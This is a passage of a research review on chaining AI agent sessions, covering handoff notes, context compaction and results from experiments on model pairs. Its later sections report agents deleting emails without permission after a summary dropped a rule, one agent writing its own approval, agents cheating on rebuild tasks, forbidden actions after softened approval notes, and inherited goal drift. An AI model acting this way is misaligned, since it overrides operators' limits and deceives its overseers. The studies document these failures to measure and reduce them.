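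The average response was 30–45% shorter in hours three to five than in the first two hours, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 had the largest drop, from about 1,008 tokens to 555. Scores also improved more slowly. Li and colleagues treat response length as a rough measure of how hard the agent is reasoning, and call the pattern "long-horizon deceleration".

However, shorter responses are weak evidence of worse thinking. Late in a contest, an agent may only need to adjust a setting and start another training run. Some agents also finished early, so the later hours cover a different mix of contests. In one case from the same paper, Kimi K3 returned to a satellite-positioning contest and wrote shorter responses than in its previous session, but made the correction that won a bronze medal.

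### Two agents taking turns

As a remedy, Li and colleagues tried a small chain in which two agents from different companies take turns on a shared workspace. Each session ends after at most five experiments. The other agent then starts with an empty context and continues from the same code, trained models and saved results. Each agent uses the harness its developer built or recommends, and gets no special knowledge about the contests. In the last 15 minutes of the six hours, the agent that did not produce the latest entry reviews the saved candidates and chooses one to submit.

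When Claude Opus 5 started and GPT-5.6 Sol was its partner, the pair earned medals in 78.2% of the contests. The best published open-source system earned medals in 70.2%, despite taking 24 hours per contest. But that system used an older, weaker model, and Claude Opus 5 alone reached 72.4%, so it is fairer to compare each pair with its stronger member working alone.

| Pair (starting agent first) | Stronger agent alone | Taking turns | Gain in points |
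|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.4% | 78.2% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 | 72.4% | 73.3% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 68.0% | 72.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 68.0% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 | 68.0% | 69.3% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Kimi K3 | 61.3% | 62.7% | 1.4 |

Every pair did better than its stronger member, but the average gain was only about 2.7 points, or two contests out of 75. The paper's headline average gain of 6.4 points is measured against the mean of each pair's two members. Several of the gains over the stronger member are small compared with the variation between repeats, which was 4.1 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash alone. Swapping the order of the models in the first pair also changed the score by nearly five points.

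### When an interruption does no harm

The paper's mathematical model of a session has three components: the shared workspace, the best result so far, and the active agent's context. When a session ends, the next one starts with the same workspace and best result but an empty context. This makes the chain a semi-Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions whose consequences take varying amounts of time to occur.

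Suppose that in every round, the first agent has at least a chance α of leaving the work in a promising state. From there, the second agent has at least a chance β of reaching a result better than the long-run average of any single-agent setup in the comparison, in a state that none of them could reach. If the chain never loses its best result, the chance that it still lacks such a result after m rounds is at most

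(1 − αβ)^m

which shrinks towards zero. The proof works, but its assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The guarantee can also be slow to take effect. If α and β are both 0.3, it takes eight rounds, and up to 80 experiments, to guarantee better than even odds. In the 450 runs that Li and colleagues examined closely, the chains averaged about four sessions, or two rounds.

The part about interruption is more useful. At the moment when the cap stops an agent, let Q be the further improvement to expect if that agent continues with its context intact. Let V be the improvement to expect if the other agent starts with an empty one. (Both assume no more forced stops.) The advantage of interrupting is then

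A = V − Q

and an interruption does no harm on average if A is zero or more. Added up over all the interruptions in a run, the expected advantages equal the difference between the capped chain's result and that of the same chain without a cap. Some interruptions can therefore be harmful without ruining the chain, as long as their total cost is less than the margin by which the uncapped chain beats the single agents.

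Nobody measured V or Q directly. Li and colleagues chose the cap partly because the first five experiments in a session produced about 98% of its observed gains. That suggests Q is usually small by then, but it gives no estimate of V.

For the one pair tested both with and without a cap, the effect depended on which model started. With GPT-5.6 Sol starting and Kimi K3 second, the cap lowered the medal rate from 77.3% of contests to 70.7%. With Kimi starting, the cap raised it from 56.0% to 66.7%. Without a cap, the starting agent used more than 80% of the total time. When GPT started, the cap cut its share to about half, which probably explains the lower medal rate, because GPT is the stronger model alone, with a medal rate of 68.0% compared with Kimi's 54.2%. When Kimi started, it used about 81% of the time even with the cap, so extra time for GPT doesn't explain the gain.

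Smaller caps on experiments per session did even worse when GPT started. A cap of one gave 65.3% and a cap of three gave 66.7%, both below GPT working alone. These are single runs, and the uncapped chain shows how uncertain they are. Shortly before the final review, Kimi had responded in only 19 of the chain's 75 contests, so the chain was close to GPT working alone, yet it beat GPT's average by more than nine points.

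### Restart, review or a second model

The alternating chain differs from a single agent in three ways. It restarts with an empty context, brings in a different model, and ends with a review. The 78.2% therefore doesn't prove that fresh sessions beat long ones.

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the final review fairly well by keeping the recorded experiments fixed and comparing the entry each run would have submitted before the review with the one it submitted after. Across 450 runs, the review changed 40 choices and raised the number of medals from 311 to 319, an average gain of 1.8 percentage points, and no run lost a medal. For Claude Opus 5 followed by GPT, however, the medal count was 58 both before and after, so the review doesn't explain the best result.

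The paper's comparisons don't separate the effect of restarting from the effect of bringing in a second model, because no chain has Claude Opus 5 hand off to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5. Changing the cap doesn't separate them either, because every extra restart also brings in the other model.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Responses in the alternating chains kept 86% of their early length, compared with 61% for the matched single agents. Restarts alone could explain this difference. But of the 655 sessions that ended before the cap or the deadline, 248 produced no accepted experiment, so an empty context often brought no new progress. The detailed cases suggest more of a role for the second model. In a contest on predicting volcanic eruptions, GPT and Claude reused and corrected each other's methods, and their final error was 46.5% below that of the best of six single-agent runs. Li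 and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't show how often this happens.

The ledger experiment in the previous section is better evidence that restarting helps. Anchan and Sen used the same small model for the single long session and for the chain of short ones, and the chain still did better. But their model was weak and the task simple, and nobody has shown the same result for a leading model on six hours of research.

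Whether the gain comes from mixing models or from restarting matters for safety as well as performance. If most of it comes from mixing models, developers have a commercial reason to build chains whose sessions do not share weights. A model that counts its own copies as itself would then have less reason to help the next session towards a shared distant goal. If restarting is enough, the cheapest chain uses one model throughout, and such a model would still have that reason to help the next session.

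### Harnesses that go stale

Any such advantage may also be temporary. Li and colleagues compared three research harnesses built for machine-learning work with DeepSeek's general harness on 16 of the contests, using an older and a newer DeepSeek model.

| Harness | Hours allowed | Medals with V4-Flash | Medals with V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own | 6 | 16.7% | 77.1% |
| ScienceFlow | 24 | 25.0% | 68.8% |
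| MLEvolve | 12 | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | 24 | 6.3% | 37.5% |

With the older model, two of the specialised harnesses did better than DeepSeek's own. With the newer one, all three did worse, although they had two to four times as much time. Li and colleagues call this "harness staleness". They suggest that DeepSeek may have trained the newer model to work with its own harness, in which case that harness improved along with the model. The sample is small, and ScienceFlow trailed by little more than one medal, but the other two were well behind.

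A chain is also a harness, and its session limits are based on a guess about when a model stops making progress. Anthropic has already dropped context resets that a newer model no longer needed. Li and colleagues tried newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in a 48-hour chain that sped up a piece of code. After more than 34 hours, the chain reached its best result, which was within 2% of the leading score on a public leaderboard. But this was one selected run, and neither model attempted the task alone for comparison.

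## What is lost when one agent takes over from another

The earlier example of a ten-piece project assumed that each handoff keeps the work intact 97% of the time. Whether real handoffs do as well depends largely on what the next session receives. At a minimum, it gets the files. It may also get the full record of the previous session, including every command, output and comment, or a handoff note. The note can be a free-form summary or have fixed fields for details such as changed files, failed tests and remaining doubts.

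Files hold the results of the work but few of the reasons for it. The next agent can see that a function has changed, but not which other fixes failed or whether the tests have run since. The full session record contains all of this, but it soon becomes too long to read. A summary is short enough, but its writer must choose what to keep without knowing what later sessions will need. A template with fixed fields helps the writer remember the usual items, but an unusual one may not fit any field.

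Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, show why no summary can be entirely safe. Let H₁ and H₂ be two histories and let C(H) be the summary of a history. Because a summary leaves things out, two different histories can have the same one:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

Different histories can produce the same summary, and a successor with only the summary cannot tell which one happened. For example, the agent in session 40 might write "all tests pass" whether a certain test passed on the first run or failed twice before passing. An agent looking for an intermittent fault in session 60 would need to know which happened.

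### Taking over a half-finished repair

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much a successor has to work out again. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with tests that show whether a repair works. Each task takes a person between 15 minutes and four hours. An open model, Qwen3.6-27B, began every repair. They stopped it after its first change to the source code, after the first test result that followed, and, in the 31 tasks where this happened, after its first change in response to a failed test.

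This gave 181 interruption points. From each one, a fresh agent continued with the same files and one of four kinds of handoff. The successor was Qwen again, Google's Gemma or Mistral's Devstral, making 2,172 runs in total. The table gives the median number of logged events per run (agent actions and tool replies) and the share of tasks solved.

| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
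|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Files and full record | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Files and free summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Files and structured note | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Passing on context cut the successor's work by 20–59%. The 20% figure, for Gemma with structured notes, has the weakest support, since a comparison of matched runs puts the reduction between 1% and 18%. With the full record, the first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters, about nine times as long as with a note. The full record still halved the total text that successors read, because they needed far fewer steps. Notes reduced reading by a similar amount, but the figures leave out the work of writing them.

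The effect on tasks solved was smaller and less consistent. The full record brought a statistically significant gain for all three successors, but notes did so only for Devstral. The solved rates also overstate the successors' performance, because Qwen had already fixed the fault at 61 of the 181 interruption points. At the 110 points where the repair was merely unfinished, successors with files alone solved 14–24% of tasks, and the best kind of handoff for each model raised this to 24–28%. At these points, Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with no note.

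The 61 finished repairs are a rough check on the assumed 97%, because they show how often an agent that takes over breaks something that already works. With files alone, Gemma left 95% of the finished repairs working, Qwen 89% and Devstral 77%. With notes, the figure was between 92% and 98%. So 97% is near the top of the range. The work would survive nine handoffs in a row 76% of the time at 97%, but 63% of the time at 95% and about 35% at 89%. An agent in the code rewrite might do better, since it usually starts a new module and has less reason to change the old ones.

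No kind of handoff worked best in every case. One repair succeeded only when the successor had the full record. Another succeeded only with the structured note, which identified the fault, the relevant test and a doubt about the partial fix. In a third case, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed. The successor that received it failed, while those given the summary or the full record succeeded.

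Counting only finished tasks can hide most of the extra work that lost context causes. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), Shuyu Liu deleted the older part of agents' histories during a simulated planning task. GPT-5.5 then made about three times as many calls to look up information, but finished about as many tasks as before (85%, compared with 80%). The same deletion did not cause this increase in a simulated household, where the agent could look around again. An agent can therefore replace lost context more easily if the facts are still in the code than if they appeared only in an old test log.

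### What summaries leave out and what they add

The two kinds of note did about equally well on these repairs. Structure made more difference in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026), which compared notes of equal length on 739 artificial tasks, such as finishing work on a customer's order. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 42.8% of the tasks with a free-form summary, 52.1% with a structured note and 57.9% with the full history. The length limit cut off some of the summaries, but structured notes also scored higher on tasks where the summary was not cut off.

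Even with the full history, the model had to work out the current state itself. When the researchers supplied the correct state, GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 85.3% of the tasks. Agents can still repeat work that a note clearly marks as finished. In 114 runs where the structured note recorded a change of address as done, two agents made the change again. Structured notes beat a plain copy of the most recent part of the record for all six models tested, but when the scoring added one requirement about the order's status, the plain copy did better for five of them.

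Free-form summaries also introduce material that was never in the record. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps as well as events. The model writing the summary must then reason about the task afresh, and the next agent cannot tell guesses from established facts. They also examined 667 summaries from OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A judging model found no source for up to 18% of all entries and up to 68% of to-do items.

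In one run, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary reduced this to sending the film list, and the agent sent every title on it. Of 35 failed runs that Min and Chen traced, 29 failed on an action that carried out a specific summary entry. Nothing the agent had observed supported 22 of those entries, and 3 contradicted what it had observed. The agent might have made some of these mistakes without a summary, so the entries may not have caused all 29 failures. But summaries did lower the success rate on a separate set of tasks, where GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 84.1% of the time with its full history and 76.8% with OpenClaw's summaries.

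Deleting unsupported entries before the agent saw them made success 2.1–8.9% more consistent across repeated runs. A stronger summarising model also helped in *CompactionRL* (2026), raising an unchanged agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 49.0% to 55.5%. Summaries can lose the user's instructions as well as facts about the work.

### When the successor is stronger or weaker

A chain can use more than one model. A developer might run most sessions on a cheap model and bring in an expensive one when the work stalls, or have the expensive model do the hard thinking and the cheap one finish. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *The Handoff Tax*, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two pairs of models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol.

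The switch came at one of seven points, none later than the midpoint of the first model's usual range of run lengths. The second model always received the edited files. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task, counting only tasks still unfinished at the switch. Those tasks differ depending on the starting model, so each model's score when working alone varies between columns.

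| | Haiku, then Opus | Luna, then Sol | Opus, then Haiku | Sol, then Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
| Switch with full record | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Switch with first model's summary | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
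| Switch with files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| Discard the work and restart with the stronger model | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 | | |

A stronger model that inherited the weaker one's full record recovered less than half of the quality gap between them, 47% for Opus and 36% for Sol. For the Claude pair, discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus was cheaper and better, even counting the cost of the discarded work. Restarting also looks attractive for the GPT pair, since it solves four more tasks in every hundred than continuing from Luna's files and costs one cent more. Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart figures by combining separate runs.

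The record helps in the other direction, when Haiku takes over from Opus or Luna takes over from Sol. Haiku solved 65.6% of tasks with Opus's record and 60.9% with only Opus's files. Luna's success rate was 81.0% with Sol's record and 75.4% without it.

This is probably because a record helps when it contains better thinking than the agent reading it would produce alone. A strong model's record includes a diagnosis and a plan that a weaker model might never reach. Without a record, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with a summary, and Luna took twice as many, presumably because they had to reconstruct what was missing. A weak model's record includes guesses and dead ends that a stronger model would have avoided on its own but may follow after reading them.

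Step counts for the GPT pair fit this account. By subtraction, Sol took about 7 further steps with Luna's record, 15 with only the files and 17 when it started over. It may have accepted Luna's approach and stopped too soon. The Claude pair shows no similar drop, since Opus took about 27 further steps with or without Haiku's record. But the record clearly made each step more expensive, at 2.2 times the cost with a summary, because Opus had to process Haiku's long history every time. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work raised its success rate only from 69.3% to 70.5%, so mistaking the work for its own is not Opus's main problem.

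The pattern changes when the history consists more of facts than of attempts. In web research, given Luna's full record, Sol recovered 96% of the quality gap, though restarting would still have been cheaper. In conversations where the user revealed requirements one at a time, Opus recovered 86% of the gap when it took over from Haiku. The task was incomplete until the last requirement arrived, so the model working at the end mattered most.

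These results are compatible with those of KC and Budathoki. Their successors were either the same model as the first agent or models of similar size. The full record helped all three successors, and Devstral, which had done worst with files alone, gained the most. A chain that uses one model throughout should therefore benefit from the full record as long as the record is short enough to read.

### Eight short lives against one long one

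In the coding experiments, a successor could always read the original description of the fault, and each task was handed over only once. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied chains of eight agents that had to discover the rules. Each of the 56 "worlds" is a small text program in which an agent types short actions until it reaches a goal it hasn't been told about, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that ends its "life". Five marks on the screen show its progress.

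The rules of every world fit into 300 characters. A small reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives when given such a statement of the rules, and in 0.6% without it. A 300-character note can therefore hold everything a successor needs, if its writer knows what to include.

One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, each of which can be off, dim, bright or blinking. The first button starts a timed operation and earns the first mark. The second completes the operation, but only if the agent has set the dials to match two of the lamps and made one further move. If three moves pass without a correct completion, everything stops. The agent wins by completing the operation four times.

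Suppose the first agent presses the first button, turns a dial, sees a lamp blink and dies. It can report that the button earned a mark and that something ended the life soon afterwards. The blinking lamp means nothing to it, so it leaves that out. The second agent starts with different settings, sees a dim lamp and also dies. Someone with both observations might suspect that the lamps show where to set the dials, but the first agent never passed its observation on. The notes Liu prints from one chain show the result, a growing collection of guesses about what ended each life.

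Liu compared these chains with a single agent that played eight lives and remembered all of them. Both met the same starting situations in the same order. All six models learned less in the chain. Over the last four lives, gpt-6.1-sol averaged 4.41 marks out of 5 with full memory and 3.77 in the chain, compared with 1.96 for agents that knew nothing. After eight generations, the chain had reached the single agent's level after about four lives, or closer to three for two of the weaker models.

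Two further chains show where the loss arises. In one, each new agent reads the complete record of all earlier lives. In the other, each agent reads a 300-character note, but the writer of that note can consult the complete record. Let M be the score of the single agent with full memory, F the score of the chain that passes on the full record, C the score of the chain whose notes come from the full record, and R the score of the ordinary chain, whose notes come from the previous note and one life. The loss then splits exactly into three parts:

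M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The first part of the loss comes from changing agents, the second from compressing once, and the third from summarising summaries. The table shows each part in marks, on the ten worlds where each model lost the most.

| Model | Changing agents | Compressing once | Summarising summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
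| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

Changing agents caused no measurable loss, and gpt-6-astra did slightly better with fresh agents. For the two stronger models, summarising summaries caused most of the loss. Writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss for gpt-6.1-sol and 82% for gpt-6-astra, but only 40% for gpt-5.6-terra, which was worse at summarising a long record.

These percentages may be somewhat too high. Liu picked the worlds with the largest losses, and part of a large loss is usually bad luck that new runs would not repeat. Across all 56 worlds, notes written from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that gpt-6.1-sol lost, or about 61%, so the main finding still holds.

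Better instructions for writing the notes made little difference. On its ten worst worlds, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.65 in the ordinary chain and 1.57 when Liu asked for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Lengthening the notes to 1,500 characters helped much more, raising the score to 3.83, slightly above the 3.47 the model reached with 300-character notes written from the full record. Longer notes probably help because they have room for observations that nobody understands yet.

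The chains usually kept the conclusions they had but rarely reached new ones. When a rule was correct in one note by gpt-6.1-sol, it was also correct in the next note 89% of the time. A rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time, and a later agent corrected a wrong rule only 16% of the time.

A long-running agent that repeatedly compacts its history has the same problem, since it often works from a summary of a summary. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes OpenClaw's method, which merges each new stretch of work into the previous summary. Liu's result therefore counts against chains only when the alternative is an agent that can keep its whole history in context, which no agent can do on a three-week project.

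### Chains of people

Liu modelled the study on an experiment in which people seemed to lose almost nothing. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021), ten chains of eight people played ten simple video games. Each player had two lives per game, then edited the message they had received and passed it on. Part of their bonus depended on how well the next player did.

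In most games, the average chain got as far as the average person who played alone with unlimited lives, and used about as many lives. This was despite each new player in a chain having to start at the first level, while people playing alone restarted at the level they had lost.

The people probably had an easier task than Liu's agents. Successive players met the same levels, so even a route through them was worth passing on, whereas each of Liu's agents started from a new situation. Many of Liu's worlds also take several lives to work out. People could edit the message they inherited, and the median length grew from two sentences to six, but this explains little of the difference, because gpt-6.1-sol scored only 1.98 when Liu asked it to edit its inherited message. The comparison among people is also not closely controlled, since Tessler and colleagues took their solo players from an earlier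 study with different recruitment and pay. People can play a version of Liu's worlds, which would allow a direct test, but Liu reports no such results.

### What to pass on

The best-supported rule for a chain is to save the raw record of every session and let whoever writes the next note consult it. The successor still reads only a short note, so the record takes up storage but none of the successor's context window. A life in Liu's worlds lasted at most 60 moves, so a writer could read the records of all the earlier lives. On a project the size of the Bun rewrite, the record would be too long to read in full, and the writer would have to search it. Searching works less well for details that nobody would know to look for, such as the blinking lamp.

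Even so, adding search to a summary works better than a summary alone. Chai and colleagues tested an open model on agent histories of about a million tokens. The model succeeded on 32% of tasks with a summary, 42% with a summary and text search, and 50% with KVMEM, their own system, which stores the model's internal representation of old text and reloads the relevant parts. On 16 long coding tasks with four attempts at each, the model succeeded 31 times with KVMEM and 28 times with summaries, a difference that could easily be chance.

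Notes should also separate observations from plans and, ideally, link each claim to the command or test output that supports it. A template with fixed fields, like the checklists hospitals use at shift changes, works for facts the writer already has, such as which files changed and which test failed, but it cannot supply a rule the writer has not worked out.

If a session gets stuck and the developer switches to a stronger model, that model should probably receive the files without the transcript, or start that piece of work again.

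Applying any of these rules to a hundred handoffs goes beyond the evidence. The coding experiments had one handoff each, mostly on tasks that take people less than four hours, and Liu's chains had eight agents. The studies tested few model families, and five of Liu's six models came from OpenAI. Liu's results are also mixed on what would happen in longer chains. Average scores were still rising at the eighth agent, but the share of rules that gpt-6.1-sol's notes stated correctly had levelled off at about half by the fifth.

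The timing of a handoff may matter as much as its contents. Chaining lowered scores by only 0.03 marks on worlds that gpt-6.1-sol could solve alone within two lives, but by 1.01 on worlds it solved after more than four lives or never. In the coding experiment, successors given only the files had the most work to do when the first agent had just begun to respond to a failed test. Both results support ending a session when the agent has finished working something out, even if sessions then vary in length. An agent can probably translate a module within five hours, but tracing an intermittent fault may take much longer, and the short limits required by the safety argument would do the most damage on that kind of work.

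## Erosion of instructions and drift of goals along a chain

Handoff notes carry rules as well as facts. In the code rewrite, the programmer might tell the first session never to edit the old program's tests, because an agent could make a bad translation pass by changing a test. Session 41 receives that rule only through a handoff note, which may omit it or word it too loosely to forbid anything. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls a safety rule's loss of force "constraint drift" and points out that the rule may still be in the prompt or the summary when an agent breaks it. The goal can also shift while every rule stays in place.

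If only the notes carry a rule, the risk of losing it compounds with each session. If each note keeps the rule 97% of the time, the figure assumed earlier for the work itself, the rule reaches the hundredth session about 5% of the time. Measured retention rates are much lower. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compact 20 real agent configurations using Claude Code's compaction prompt. The model kept 53% of the safety rules after one round and 10% after five.

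### Rules that disappear

Most of the experiments test an agent that compacts its own history, which is in effect a handoff by note.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an email agent an inbox of 460 messages and asked it to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". They based the test on an incident in February 2026, when an agent reportedly began deleting the email of an AI alignment director at Meta after a compaction. Their agent, gpt-oss-120b, had a working delete tool throughout. The harness compacted the agent's history once it passed 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then sent a message such as "keep going".

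In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule against doing so. When the scripted user repeated the rule straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one case it wrote something resembling an approval itself and then acted on it. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages, so the 30% is a rough estimate.

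In a larger set of tests, the same team placed one rule in a long history and checked whether it survived summarising. The methods kept 17% of the rules on average, and rules survived more often when the history was shorter. On one set of agent records, the best open model kept about 90% of rules when it compacted 10,000 tokens, 59% at 50,000 and 36% at 100,000. But shorter sessions need more handoffs. If each handoff carries the same risk, a rule has about a 35% chance of surviving either two handoffs of 50,000 tokens or ten of 10,000, which is close to the 36% for a single handoff of 100,000. On these figures, splitting the same work into shorter sessions makes almost no difference to how many rules survive.

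Summaries of real work keep many more instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 coding sessions between people and agents and found 269 instructions that still applied when the agent compacted its history. About 81% survived in the next summary, though a second AI judge put the figure closer to 75%. Wang and colleagues' 17% is probably too low for a good model on a coherent project, because they used mostly smaller open models and many of their histories were separate conversations joined together, with the rule stated once at the start.

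However, the surviving 81% is unevenly spread across types of instruction. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the rules. A feature omitted from the summary is also easier to recover, because the next agent can often infer it from the files. A rule against editing the tests leaves no trace in the files, because an agent that obeys it doesn't change the tests.

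The same study tracked whether three rules survived repeated compactions. Agents had to rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation, and the rules forbade copying the original, using the internet, or wrapping the old program in a new one. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.9 and the thirtieth left out 2.7, even though the models were instructed to include constraints that should persist. Part of this rise is probably due to a changing mix of models, since some stopped compacting earlier than others. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often and left out 2.7 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 compacted less and left out 0.5.

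The cheating in some runs began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why it started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may even cause rules to be lost, because an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it.

Other experiments do show that a missing rule can cause violations. In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then asked for something the rule forbade. No model broke a rule that was still in its full history. After one compaction, they broke the rules 30% of the time, and after four rounds, 78%. To isolate the cause, Chen edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rules 60% of the time when the summary left them out and never when the rules were restored.

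The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's. A chain that saves money by having a weak model write its notes could therefore cause a later model that usually follows the rules to break them. The risk is greatest for rules specific to one project or company. Violations of these rules rose by 50 percentage points after compaction, while violations of rules against things models already tend to refuse, such as disclosing someone's social security number, rose by only 6 points.

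### From "must" to "maybe"

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that lose their force as they pass from one agent to the next. In one case, a user wants to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but the security team has not approved it. A reviewing agent correctly reports that the summary cannot be sent without approval. The agent writing the handoff note then calls the approval "a formality that will be completed after". The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing but tries to send the summary anyway.

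The study covered 1,296 such episodes with six model configurations. In each episode, the reviewer had correctly identified the problem, and only the note changed afterwards. The researchers counted a rule as deactivated if the note dropped it or no longer presented it as a condition for acting. The table shows the main ways of passing on the rule.

| How the rule reached the next agent | Rule deactivated | Forbidden action |
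|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, with the rule's details kept in fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Replaced by a similar case from the past | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded by repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Shortened several times in a row | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |

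Repeated shortening damaged the most notes, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions. This is probably because those notes often contained something that looked like permission and didn't name anyone who had to give it. An agent can easily write such a note near the end of its session, when it has good reason to pass on unresolved questions and "check approval if needed" sounds responsible.

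These rates don't predict how working chains will behave, because the researchers set up each kind of rewriting on purpose and told the acting agent that an explicit block was binding but a caveat was not. Once a note had turned the block into a caveat, an agent that went ahead was following its instructions. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini took no forbidden actions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning took one in 58% of all its episodes, counting those where the rule arrived intact.

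An agent can also stop following a rule that nobody has rewritten. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) kept a rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model sees throughout, while an agent worked through twelve coding tasks. One rule was to save time by reusing an earlier login check, and the code contained comments objecting to this as unsafe. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. It kept obeying when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

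Some operators would welcome that particular disobedience. But violations tended to increase as the agent worked, which is some reason to hand the work to a new session. The new session would not remember the arguments the previous one had read, though it would find any comments still in the files.

### When the goal itself shifts

"Goal drift" means that the goal an agent's behaviour serves has moved away from the one it was given. An agent that breaks a rule may still be pursuing the right goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in agents that managed a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent's real goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, but it was told to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to minimising emissions.

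Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the profit phase had lasted 64 trading quarters and over 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Agents failed to sell the stocks they had bought for profit more often than they bought new stocks of the wrong kind.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift went away, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, and drift grew as the nonsense accumulated. They call this only suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of earlier behaviour in their context. If they are right, drift along a chain depends mainly on how much of the earlier behaviour each new session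 reads.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They scored drift in each quarter as

0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/T

where A is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M the money in stocks that work against it, and T the whole budget. A score of 0 means that all the money serves the goal, and 1 means that all of it works against it. Told to maximise profit and pressed for 30 quarters by messages about the environment, the newer models stayed at or very near 0.

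The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted. Each successor received the full record, and the original goal was still in its system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with extended reasoning, generally recognised the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

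### Whether a fresh session corrects drift

So a successor that gets the original goal may still drift if it also reads a record of another agent pursuing a different one. Neither study tested giving the new session the goal and the current state of the work without a transcript, as a careful chain would. If copying explains the drift, leaving out the transcript should remove much of it.

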